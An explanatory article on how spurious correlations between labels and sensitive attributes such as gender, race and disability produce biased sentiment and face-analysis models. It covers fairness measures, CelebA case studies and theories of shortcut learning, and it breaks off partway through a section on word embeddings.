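# Spurious correlations with sensitive attributes in sentiment analysis and face detection, and why the bias persists

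## The tasks, the terms and two kinds of bias

Sentiment analysis automatically scores how positive or negative a piece of text is. In the broad sense, it also includes recognising emotions such as anger and joy. Face detection finds where the faces are in an image. Sentiment scores help companies sort reviews and comments, and face detection is the first step when a phone checks its owner's face or a camera counts the people in a shop. Engineers build both kinds of program by machine learning. A training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit a large set of examples to which people have attached the right answers, or labels, so nobody writes the rules by hand.

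Programs built this way often treat demographic groups differently. A sentiment program may lower its score when only the name in a sentence changes, and a face detector may miss dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people. Researchers have used the word "bias" for all of this, though the causes vary and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. One cause that has drawn particular attention is a link in the training examples between the label and a characteristic such as gender or race, which the program comes to rely on. Other disparities arise without such a link.

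### What a sentiment model takes in and returns

A sentiment model takes text and returns a number, often from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) reports that one such model gave the sentence "I hate Taylor Swift" a score of −0.40. Many applications need a category rather than a number, so the developer picks a threshold, such as 0, and labels everything below it negative.

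Whether a difference in scores changes the label depends on the threshold. The same model returned −0.10 for "I hate Katy Perry" and −0.60 for "I hate Rihanna", although all three sentences express the same feeling. With the threshold at 0, all three are labelled negative, despite their different scores. If a moderator asked for sentences below −0.50, only the one about Rihanna would turn up.

### Detection, classification and matching

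*Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for non-specialists, divides the field into three tasks. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face, usually by drawing a box around each one. Face attribute classification describes what kind of face it is by attaching a label, such as a gender, a hair colour or a smile. This includes most so-called emotion recognition, and Buolamwini and colleagues warn that the label "happy" normally means that the person is smiling, whatever they feel. Face matching addresses whose face it is by determining whether two images show the same person.

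The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes face matching as a fixed sequence of steps. A detector finds the face and may rotate, centre and shrink it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels. A feature extractor, now usually a neural network, turns those pixels into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator then computes a similarity score for two templates, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. Attribute classification is a separate task that starts from the same cropped face after detection.

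Every step after detection therefore needs the cropped face. If the detector misses a face, there is no template to compare and nothing to classify. For example, a traveller whose face goes undetected at an automatic gate gets neither a match nor a mismatch. Statistics can easily omit these failures, because an accuracy figure for a classifier or a matcher may cover only the faces that reached it. Detectors are less likely to miss faces in posed photographs. In a passport picture the face is at a known place in the frame, as Buolamwini and colleagues note, whereas in surveillance footage software has to find it.

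Everyday language doesn't clearly separate these tasks. "Facial recognition" has no universally accepted definition, and some definitions include guessing a person's age or emotions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). In 2023, the US standards institute NIST split its testing programme into one track for matching faces and another for analysing them without identifying anyone.

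### Sensitive attributes and spurious correlations

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic such as gender, race, skin tone, age, disability or dialect on which a system's output should not improperly depend. Some dependence is proper, since a program that estimates age has to respond to age. In text, the attribute mostly reaches a model through identity terms, which are names, pronouns or phrases that mark a person as a member of a group. In pictures, the recorded attribute is often a guess. In *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026), one annotator recorded the perceived ethnicity and sex of the faces in 16,256 images.

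Training data contain a spurious correlation between a label and an attribute when

P(label | attribute) ≠ P(label)

for a reason that the task does not license. The inequality is a matter of counting. CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, is the usual illustration. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, report that women make up 95% of the people with blond hair in it. They make up only 58.3% of the collection as a whole, on the figures of Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*. If hair colour and gender were unrelated, the two percentages would agree. By Bayes' rule the gap means that a woman's picture is about 1.6 times as likely as the average picture to carry the label "blond", and a man's about an eighth as likely. Blond men are the conflicting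 group here, the examples in which the correlation does not hold.

Counting how often a feature and a label occur together cannot settle whether the task justifies linking them. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) tried to avoid that judgement by arguing that, in a language-understanding task, every correlation between the label and a single simple feature is spurious, so P(label | word) should be the same for all labels. On this view, even "amazing" should carry no information about the sentiment of a film review, because the word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence.

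In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) responded with a toy grammar that produces sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, the noun and the adjective will both correlate with positive labels. But changing "pizza" to "movie" normally doesn't change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Even in this three-part toy sentence, the strict condition holds only if topic and sentiment are unrelated and negation is perfectly balanced, which is rare in real text. For bias against groups, Eisenstein's approach is more useful, because the strict condition doesn't distinguish "amazing" from a person's name. However, it requires someone who knows the task to specify what should make no difference. In Eisenstein's example, changing the actors' names in a film review should not change its sentiment, although good actors may well appear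 in well-liked films.

Researchers rarely spell that judgement out. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that a correlation would not generalise to new data. Other objections were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers) or harmful (80 papers). Some papers included more than one of these objections.

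When the link is real, one of these reasons can apply without the other. In toxicity scoring, a task closely related to sentiment analysis, a program rates how abusive a comment is. Many minority groups attract a lot of abuse online, so comments that mention gay people are abusive more often than the average comment. Bell and Wang treat this as a true and stable correlation. It may well hold on new data, and penalising the word "gay" might even make a program slightly more accurate on average. But the program would also penalise people who use the word neutrally, many of them gay.

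The link between a group's name and abuse counts as spurious here, even if it is one of the base rates that every classifier uses. The classifier is meant to judge whether a comment is abusive, and the name doesn't make it so. Replacing it with another group's name doesn't change whether a sentence is friendly or insulting. The link also fails on exactly the innocent mentions of the group. Calling it spurious is partly a moral judgement about who should bear the errors, and someone who cared only about average accuracy could reject that judgement.

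### Prediction dependence and error disparity

Li and colleagues reviewed 415 papers on bias and found widespread confusion between two problems, prediction dependence and error disparity. Some papers cited one as their motivation and then addressed the other. Prediction dependence means that the output changes when only the sensitive attribute, or a sign of it, changes. Error disparity means that the system makes mistakes at different rates for different groups, whatever the cause. Measuring error disparity requires the correct answers, while prediction dependence can be detected from the outputs alone.

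Suppose a sentiment model takes 0.02 off every sentence that contains a certain name. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 0.

| Sentence | Score with "she" | Score with the name | Label in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| … made us a wonderful dinner | 0.71 | 0.69 | positive |
| … sat by the window | 0.10 | 0.08 | positive |
| … missed the bus again | −0.34 | −0.36 | negative |

The model depends on the name in every row, but the name never changes a label, so the error rates are identical. This holds only if no sentence scores between 0 and 0.02 to begin with.

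A face detector can show the reverse. Imagine one that uses no racial cue and responds only to the contrast between facial features and their surroundings, so that it fails on low-contrast images. If cameras expose for lighter skin, photographs of darker-skinned people will more often be low in contrast, and the detector will miss more of them. A test that changed the apparent race of a face and held contrast fixed would find nothing. (Skin tone itself affects contrast, so what to hold fixed is a real choice, and a harder one for faces than for names.)

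Li and colleagues built both situations from artificial data, giving a simple classifier one useful number and a group marker. In one experiment, the minority supplied about 1 in 100 training examples and needed a different cut-off on the useful number. The classifier applied the majority's cut-off to everyone and did not use the marker. It predicted "positive" for 33.3% of each group, but it classified 100% of the majority correctly and 65.33% of the minority. In the other experiment, the marker matched the label in about 99 of 100 training examples, and the classifier used it. It predicted "positive" for 35.9% of one group and 64.6% of the other, although accuracy was 86% for both.

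The second demonstration is weaker than it looks because, despite equal accuracy, the kind of error differed greatly between the groups. Half of each group's test examples were actually positive. With 35.9% positive predictions and 14% errors, nearly all the mistakes about one group must have been missed positives, and by the same arithmetic nearly all those about the other were false positives. Li and colleagues' own definition counts a gap on any performance measure, which includes this one. The sentiment model, with its 0.02, is the clearer case because no error of any kind changes.

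Their formal test for dependence also differs from the one used here. It compares how often each group receives a given prediction, so a smile classifier that made no errors would fail if the women in the photographs smiled more often than the men.

### The measures

A counterfactual test compares outputs on two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership. For a name n and a model f, the counterfactual score difference is

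D(n) = average over sentences x of [f(x with n) − f(x)]

Every difference in the table of sentences is −0.02, so D(n) = −0.02. Prabhakaran and colleagues introduced this measure for names that replace pronouns, and others have applied it to phrases. In *Automated Ableism* (2023), for example, adding disability terms lowered the scores of two sentiment tools, VADER by 0.25 and TextBlob by 0.21. Because rises and falls can cancel in an average, Prabhakaran and colleagues also report how much each sentence's score varies across names. They acknowledge that a name's meaning should sometimes affect the score, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not score the same. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), such a test concerns a property that an analyst *believes* to be causally irrelevant to the label.

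The remaining measures need correct answers. The next table, also invented, follows 200 faces through a detector and then a smile classifier.

| Group | True expression | Faces present | Faces detected | Labelled "smiling" | Labelled "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | smiling | 62 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| A | not smiling | 38 | 35 | 7 | 28 |
| B | smiling | 26 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| B | not smiling | 74 | 60 | 3 | 57 |

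Recall for a group g is the share of its faces that the detector finds:

Recall(g) = detected faces of g ÷ all faces of g

Recall is 95/100 = 0.95 for group A and 80/100 = 0.80 for group B. A face counts as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true box by a required amount, so recall falls as that amount rises. Moussi and colleagues measure the gap between groups by the standard deviation of the groups' recalls, which is 0.075 here.

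For the classifier, a false positive is an unsmiling face labelled "smiling" and a false negative is a smile it missed:

False positive rate(g) = false positives in g ÷ all true negatives and false positives in g

False negative rate(g) = false negatives in g ÷ all true positives and false negatives in g

Group A has a false positive rate of 7/35 = 0.20 and a false negative rate of 3/60 = 0.05. Group B's rates are 3/60 = 0.05 and 6/20 = 0.30. Equalized odds, a fairness criterion, requires both rates to be equal across groups. In face matching, the same terms apply to pairs of images. Accepting images of two different people as the same person is a false positive, and rejecting two images of the same person is a false negative.

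Worst-group accuracy divides the examples more finely, by attribute and label together, and takes the lowest result:

Worst-group accuracy = minimum over (attribute, label) of correct ÷ total

The four rows give accuracies of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.95, so the lowest is 0.70, for smiling members of group B. Overall accuracy is 156/175, or 0.89, and accuracy is almost the same in group A as in group B. The 0.70 excludes faces that the detector missed. If those count as failures, the system handles only 14 of the 26 smiling faces in group B correctly, or 54%.

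Average-error training minimises the mean loss over all examples, which gives large groups more influence on the result, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explains. A model can therefore have good average accuracy but perform poorly on its worst group. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong indicator that a model relies on a spurious correlation. That is a reasonable first suspicion, but a group with few training examples or bad photographs can produce the same drop, so the suspicion needs support from a counterfactual test or a change in the training data.

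### Where disparities come from

Four causes account for most of the bias described below. A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the label and a sensitive attribute, which the program then uses as evidence for the label. Scarcity means the data hold too few examples of a group for the program to fit that group well. Poor image capture means that lighting, exposure or camera quality removes facial detail before any analysis starts, and removes more of it for some people than for others. Labels are biased when the people who assign them judge the same words or the same expression differently depending on whose they are.

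The causes overlap. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists imbalance between groups among the sources of spurious correlations, and annotators who hear anger more readily in one dialect than in another create a correlation between dialect and anger in the labels. Biased labels are also the hardest of the four causes to detect from error rates, because if the same annotators labelled the test data, a program that repeats their mistakes will score as correct.

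## How training turns a correlation into a rule

A correlation in the training data does harm only once training builds it into a model. Training that minimizes average error does this because it measures only the average loss, and using an attribute that correlates with the label helps lower that loss, whatever the reason for the correlation.

### When the attribute is the better clue

Suppose a program must choose between two equally common labels and has two clues. One is a feature that the task is about, such as the wording of a review, and it agrees with the label 90% of the time. The other is a sensitive attribute, which agrees with the label 95% of the time. Given the label, the clues go wrong independently of each other. Out of 1,000 training examples, that gives:

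| Task feature | Attribute | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855 |
| right | wrong | 45 |
| wrong | right | 95 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 |

The strength of a clue is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong. That is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the task feature and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the attribute. Independent evidence adds up, so if the clues and the label all take the values +1 and −1, the best score is

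score = 2.20 × task feature + 2.94 × attribute

and the program picks the label with the same sign. Whenever the clues conflict, the attribute outweighs the task feature. It is right in only 95 of the 140 conflicts, or 68%, but a program that has to name one label names the likelier one every time. So its answer is always the attribute's answer. It gets 950 examples right, or 95%, and it gets all 50 examples in the conflicting group wrong. A rule that used only the task feature would score 90% overall and get 45 of those 50 right.

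Gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches this rule by starting with both weights at or near zero and repeatedly adjusting them in small steps that lower the average loss. The first step for each weight is proportional to the average product of clue and label. This product is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8 for the task feature and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the attribute, so the attribute's weight grows faster at first. As the scores fit the examples better, the steps shrink, and the weights settle at 2.20 for the task feature and 2.94 for the attribute.

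Training has worked as intended, because no rule that uses these two clues can beat 95% on new examples from the same source. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss for models that output a number. Such a model can do better by relying on the feature as long as new data resemble the training data. The harm appears when the program is used on data where the attribute agrees with the label only half the time. Its accuracy then falls to 50%, while the task-feature rule would still score 90%.

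A better task feature reduces the problem without removing it. If the task feature agreed with the label 97% of the time, its log-odds would be 3.48, and it would outweigh the attribute whenever the two disagreed. The attribute would still move each score up or down by 2.94, so there would be prediction dependence even though no label changed. Most real features vary by degree, though, so the attribute decides the borderline cases. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, prove that a standard linear classifier trained on noisy features gives the attribute some weight whenever it correlates with the label in the training data, however weakly. They also trained smile classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and found that these generally became more unequal as the correlation between smiling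 and gender grew. In their example, accuracy was 95.4% for smiling women and 70.1% for smiling men.

### Blond hair in CelebA

The standard real case is a classifier that sorts CelebA's faces into blond and not blond. *ExMap* (2024) gives the make-up of the 162,770 training images:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

Blond men make up 0.85% of the images. Most of the women aren't blond either, so gender alone is a poor guide to hair colour here. But 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men, so the odds of "blond" are about 1 to 3 for a woman and 1 to 48 for a man. When the hair colour in a picture is ambiguous, a program that uses these odds needs about 15 times as much evidence to label a man blond as to label a woman blond. The difference between a woman and a man is 2.73 in log-odds. In the invented example, switching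 the attribute from −1 to +1 moves the score by about 5.9, a little over twice as much.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image network, on this task for 50 passes through the data. It then classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly. On new images, it was right 94.8% of the time overall but for only 41.1% of blond men (74 of the 180 in the test set).

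After one pass through the training data, the same network had already reached an average test accuracy of 94.6%, but its accuracy on the worst group, blond men, was only 14.2% on training images and 25.0% on new ones. The remaining 49 passes raised accuracy on blond men to almost 100% in the training set but only 41.1% on new images, so most of what the network learned about these exceptions did not generalize.

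Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, ran ordinary training on the same task with a smaller network and with the two hair labels balanced.

| Ordinary training for hair colour | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, one pass | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, strong penalty on large weights | 95.8% | 37.8% |
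| Sagawa and colleagues, 50 passes | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, best of many settings | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Seo and colleagues | 95.1% | 53.2% |

Average accuracy hardly changes across these runs, while worst-group accuracy more than doubles. A developer who looked only at the average would see little difference between the runs and might choose the second, which has the best average but one of the lowest scores for blond men.

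Blond men are rare as well as exceptions to the correlation, but accuracy on them is low not mainly because there are too few examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) kept all the blond men and randomly discarded images from the other three groups until all four were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset correctly classified 84.9% of the images in its worst group, even though the number of blond men had not changed.

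Some of the deficit comes from a general tilt towards the more common label rather than from gender. Discarding images also made "blond" as common as "not blond", and the rarity of the "blond" label lowers accuracy for blond women too. When Seo and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a finished network on balanced labels, worst-group accuracy rose by 19 points, with no change to the features that the network extracts from a face.

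Text classifiers show the same pattern. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues also trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Contradictions in the training data often contained words such as "never" or "nobody". Accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

### When the task feature would be enough

The log-odds explain why a program uses gender when the hair leaves doubt, but not why it would use gender when the hair colour is obvious, as it is in a clear photograph. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the second case, where gender adds no information once the hair colour is known, so the best rule on the training data does not need it. CelebA fits this description only approximately, since the line between blond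 and light brown is a matter of judgement and some pictures are dark. Still, the network had enough capacity to fit nearly every training image, and a rule based on hair would have classified most of them correctly. Many different rules fit the same training data, so we still need to explain why training ends at one that uses the attribute.

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules first and sometimes to stop there. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between labels needs when a classifier uses that feature alone. The fewer the pieces, the simpler the feature. A feature that is high for one label and low for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the labels alternate in five bands needs four.

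They then built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature among the test examples and measured performance again. Shuffling the simple feature made the network perform no better than guessing. Shuffling all the complex features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%, so they had enough capacity to learn them.

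A version with pictures gave the same result. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck, and the digit always matched the vehicle. Four standard image networks based their answers entirely on the digit. One of them could classify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when it could not use the digit.

In the most telling experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. The networks still used only the simple one and were about 95% accurate on new data. The log-odds alone would not predict this reliance on the less accurate feature.

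Applying this to faces requires assuming that the spurious feature is the simple one, which Shah and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. That assumption is doubtful for hair and gender. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which compares several datasets with a planted or natural shortcut, calls gender in the blond-hair task arguably the most complex of the shortcuts. Others were as plain as a watermark, but judging gender means weighing many facial details, none of which need indicate a gender by itself. The researchers therefore expected a weaker effect.

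A feature that looks complex to a person may be easy for a particular network to learn, especially one that has already trained on other pictures. To measure this directly, Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, built sets of faces in which gender and another attribute coincided exactly, trained a network on them, and checked which of the two it had learned better. They also trained one network to recognise gender and others to recognise hats, fringes or chubbiness, then retrained all of them on 1,024 images for each of 11 new attributes.

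Starting from the gender network widened the gap in false positives between women and men for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and made no difference for seven. The effect was stronger where the attribute correlated more with gender, and where gender was easier to learn than the attribute. This supports a version of the simplicity account that applies to real faces, although the analysis uses only 22 observations and the estimates are imprecise.

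A general theory would need to define what counts as a feature of a photograph. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial data because nobody had a rigorous definition. They provide one for networks with a single hidden layer. Two years later, according to *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, it was still unclear what makes one feature of a natural image easier to learn than another.

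Simplicity bias can also produce unequal errors without a spurious correlation. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can do worse on one group because that group's examples are harder for it, even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no obvious shortcut.

### What happens after every example fits

A different family of explanations looks at the later stage of training, when the program already gets every training example right. The margin of an example is its score multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), so a positive margin means a correct answer and a large one means a confident answer. For two labels, the usual loss, cross-entropy, is

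loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

The training loss never reaches zero. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss a little further, so the weights keep growing and only their proportions settle. In linear models, these proportions provably approach those of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights, by the sum of their squares, that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

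Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, noticed that a linear classifier should ignore the attribute if training finds the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. Suppose the label and both features are +1 or −1, the task feature always equals the label, and the attribute usually does. Call the features' weights t and a. The examples where the attribute agrees with the label require t + a ≥ 1, and the exceptions require t − a ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are t = 1 and a = 0, whether the exceptions are half the examples or one in a million.

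Real networks don't behave like this, and Nagarajan and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two things that the tidy case leaves out. One is that real examples vary in difficulty. When the researchers fitted a max-margin classifier to handwritten digits, the weights that it needed grew with the number of training examples, probably because a larger set contains more hard cases. A small group of exceptions therefore needs only small weights. Letting the attribute handle the majority and adding a small correction for the exceptions then takes less weight than fitting everybody by the task feature. The researchers call this imbalance a geometric skew. If r is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples, then the attribute's weight a satisfies

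1 − 2√r ≤ a ≤ 1/r − 1

When r = 0.01, a is at least 0.8, so reversing the attribute shifts a score by at least 1.6, enough to reverse a prediction with a margin of 1. As r approaches 1, the upper limit on a falls to zero and the attribute stops affecting the score. The lower limit is uninformative once r exceeds a quarter, so failure is guaranteed only when the exceptions are much easier to fit than the whole training set.

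The other omission is time, because even in the tidy case the attribute's weight takes very long to vanish. The first steps of training raise it in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which the attribute agrees with the label. Later steps reduce it, but by then the loss is small and so is each step. The attribute's influence relative to the task feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(training time), so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million. The upper bound on this influence also contains the factor ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that the attribute agrees with the label, which is 2.94 when p is 0.95.

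To test this second effect, a statistical skew, in real networks, the researchers needed data without the first effect. They made two copies of every image, one with a marker that agreed with the label and one with a marker that didn't. Then they duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new hard cases, so any change had to come from the ratio alone. The networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the marker.

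Both theorems concern linear models, and Nagarajan and colleagues take the observed growth of the weights as given. They expect deep networks to fail in additional ways on harder tasks.

### Memorising the exceptions

Puli and colleagues found a starker failure in an equally simple model. They trained it on 1,000 examples with 300 features each. One feature equals the label. Another, the shortcut, agrees with the label 90% of the time and takes the values +10 and −10 instead of +1 and −1. The other 298 are random noise. The trained model got every training example right, but it scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. That is worse than random guessing, and the model could have scored 100% by using only the feature that equals the label.

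The explanation lies in the size of the weights a classifier needs, measured by the sum of their squares. For a rough calculation with invented numbers, suppose there are 5,000 examples, 20 of them exceptions, and 3,000 noise features. A classifier that uses only the task feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut's values are so large that a weight of 0.2 on it moves every score by 2 in the shortcut's direction and adds only 0.04 to the sum.

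The 20 exceptions now have a margin of −2 and must reach +1. Training can raise each margin by 3 by putting weight on that example's noise pattern, which no other example shares. Because each pattern has 3,000 values, this adds only about 9/3,000 = 0.003 per exception to the sum of squared weights, or 0.06 for all 20. The sum is then 0.10, a tenth of what the rule that ignores the spurious correlation requires. These adjustments change the other examples' scores by only about 0.25, so the classifier still gets them right. A new exception has a different noise pattern, so its margin stays near −2 and the classifier gets it wrong.

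Researchers say a model memorises an example when it fits that example through details no other example shares. The ResNet50 appears to have done much the same with CelebA's blond men, whom it classified with almost 100% accuracy in training but 41.1% in the test.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the task feature if exceptions make up less than 10% of the data, there are enough noise features, and the shortcut's values are large enough. The result depends heavily on the last condition, which the researchers chose to reproduce the observation that networks usually learn shortcuts first. The theorem therefore explains why a classifier relies more on a prominent attribute, but not why gender would be prominent in a photograph of a face.

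If growing margins cause the problem, training that limits them should help, and Puli and colleagues tested several losses that penalise margins beyond a certain size. On the hair-colour task, these losses reached between 79.4% and 82.8% accuracy in the worst group, against 72.8% for ordinary training. That comparison is uncertain, because the ordinary figure averages two runs with a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The gap was wider when the researchers tuned every method without group labels, as most developers would have to. The new losses then reached 70.3% to 76.7%, against 57.5% for ordinary training. Results for ordinary training also varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the penalty on weights. The researchers think it did best at settings that happened to limit margins.

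The margin account and the simplicity account partly conflict. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only early training and a choice between straight and crooked boundaries, whereas the two features in their example are equally simple. Shah and colleagues found networks that settled on a boundary with a smaller margin than others available, contrary to margin maximisation. But the max-margin theorem describes linear models after unlimited training, and Shah's networks were neither linear nor trained without limit. Both effects may well operate in one network, with simplicity determining what it learns first and the margin determining what later training fails to undo.

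Larger models can memorise more, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied how this affects examples that break the correlation. They trained networks of different widths to classify hair colour in CelebA, with extra weight on the small groups to offset their size. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst-performing group in training and 25.6% in the test. The wide networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in the test, although their average accuracy was better.

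Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A model that uses the attribute has to memorise only the examples that break the correlation, while a model that uses a noisy task feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all examples. The fewer examples break the correlation, the less a model that uses the attribute has to memorise. In artificial data, making the model larger stopped hurting its performance on the worst group once the researchers removed the attribute's signal or made the groups equally large.

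In the accompanying theorem, a large enough linear model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, while a small one misclassifies less than a quarter. The proof requires that at most one in about 2,000 examples break the correlation. Such exceptions are more common in CelebA, where one image in 117 shows a blond man.

Model size is not the root cause of the bias. Larger models did harm only when training gave extra weight to small groups; under ordinary training, the worst group did badly at every model size. Puli's example, which has fewer features than training examples, also shows that a model can depend on the shortcut without being large. But when a network is trained to get the exceptions right, a larger one can more easily do so without learning anything that applies to new exceptions.

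All these models divide the data into a large majority for which the attribute points to the right label and a small minority for which it points to the wrong one. CelebA doesn't fit this division. If "woman" points to "blond", the exceptions include the 71,629 dark-haired women, who are the largest of the four groups. Only the blond men are rare. The mechanisms can still operate in CelebA, but there is no reason to expect the formulas to yield the 41.1%.

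### Predictions more skewed than the data

A program that has learned a correlation can also exaggerate it. In the example with the two clues, 95% of the people whose true label is positive have the associated attribute, but 100% of the people the program labels positive have it. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) described this effect, called bias amplification, in models trained on gender-biased data to predict several linked labels for an image at once.

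The measure is the increase in the share of women among images with a given label, from the training data to the program's predictions, averaged over labels. In the example, the increase is 5 points.

This amplification arises because the program has to give a single answer in each case. When the clues conflict, it assigns a 68% probability to the answer the attribute suggests, but gives that answer every time. If its probabilities were added up instead, the predicted share would be 95%, the same as in the data. A correlation can therefore grow in the output even when the program has estimated it perfectly. This kind of amplification requires doubtful cases, since a program that made no mistakes would not amplify anything.

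A model can have low amplification and still fail often on the conflicting group. Seo and colleagues measured an amplification of only 0.014 for hair colour, where 0 means none, in the same model that got barely half of the worst group right. For smiling, where worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, the figure was 0.002. The numbers are small because there are too few blond men to change women's share of the "blond" label much. If a program found all 2,480 blond women in CelebA's test set but only half of the 180 blond men, with no false alarms, that share would rise only from 93.2% to 96.5%.

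Later work has revised the measure. An average over labels can hide amplification because an increase for one label can cancel a decrease for another, and checking labels one at a time misses correlations that appear only in combinations. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) extends the measure to combinations of labels and compares the absolute size of the changes, using CelebA and other datasets. When a program predicts both a person's gender and activity, the original score also cannot show whether the program inferred the activity from the gender or the gender from the activity. Directed versions of the measure address this ambiguity.

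Measured bias amplification also depends on the baseline. Women make up 94.3% of the blond people in CelebA's training images and 93.2% in its test images. If a flawless classifier's predictions on the test set were compared with the training data, the classifier would appear to reduce the bias by about one percentage point, a change nearly as large as the amplification that Seo and colleagues found.

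## How names and identity terms acquire a sentiment score

In CelebA, the link between blond hair and gender came from the labelled pictures, but a sentiment program can assign a value even to a name that never appears in its labelled examples. Developers usually combine those examples with lists of positive and negative words and with numerical descriptions of words computed from huge amounts of ordinary writing. A name can acquire a sentiment value from any of these sources.

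### Labelled tweets and word lists

Few random tweets express a strong emotion, so researchers who need labelled tweets search Twitter for emotion words such as "furious" and have people rate the results. These tweets also contain the names people were using alongside those words. If a minister called Laura angers many people during the weeks of the search, "Laura" will be more common in angry tweets than in others. Average-error training will then lead a model to use the name as evidence of anger, just as it led a model to use gender as evidence of hair colour.

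The simplest programs learn one weight for each word and add up the weights in a sentence. In such a program, replacing "dad" with "mom" changes the score by the same amount in every sentence. A name that never appeared in the labelled tweets has no weight, so it doesn't affect the score.

A sentiment lexicon is a list of words with preset scores. Each word usually has only one score, so a word that is negative in some phrases is treated as negative in all of them. The default scorer in TextBlob, a free programming library, uses such a list. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) reports that TextBlob gave "My neighbour is a tall person" a score of 0.00 on a scale from −1 to +1. Replacing "tall" with "black" lowered the score to −0.16, and replacing it with "blind" lowered it to −0.50. The scores probably reflect phrases like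 "black mood" and "blind rage", but TextBlob also applies them when the words describe a person.

### Word embeddings

A lexicon covers only the words someone has put in it, but word embeddings let a program extend it to almost any word. An embedding gives each word a vector, which is a list of perhaps 300 numbers. A computer calculates these vectors from unlabelled text so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors.

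Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a test from psychology to find out what these vectors contain. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair one kind of word with another. Their version for embeddings replaces reaction time with the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a name w,

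s(w) = mean similarity of w to pleasant words − mean similarity of w to unpleasant words

and the effect size compares two groups of names:

d = (mean s in one group − mean s in the other) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the names

In GloVe, a widely used embedding trained on text from the Web, European American names were closer to the pleasant words than African American names were. The effect size d was 1.41, and it cannot exceed 2 when the groups are of equal size.

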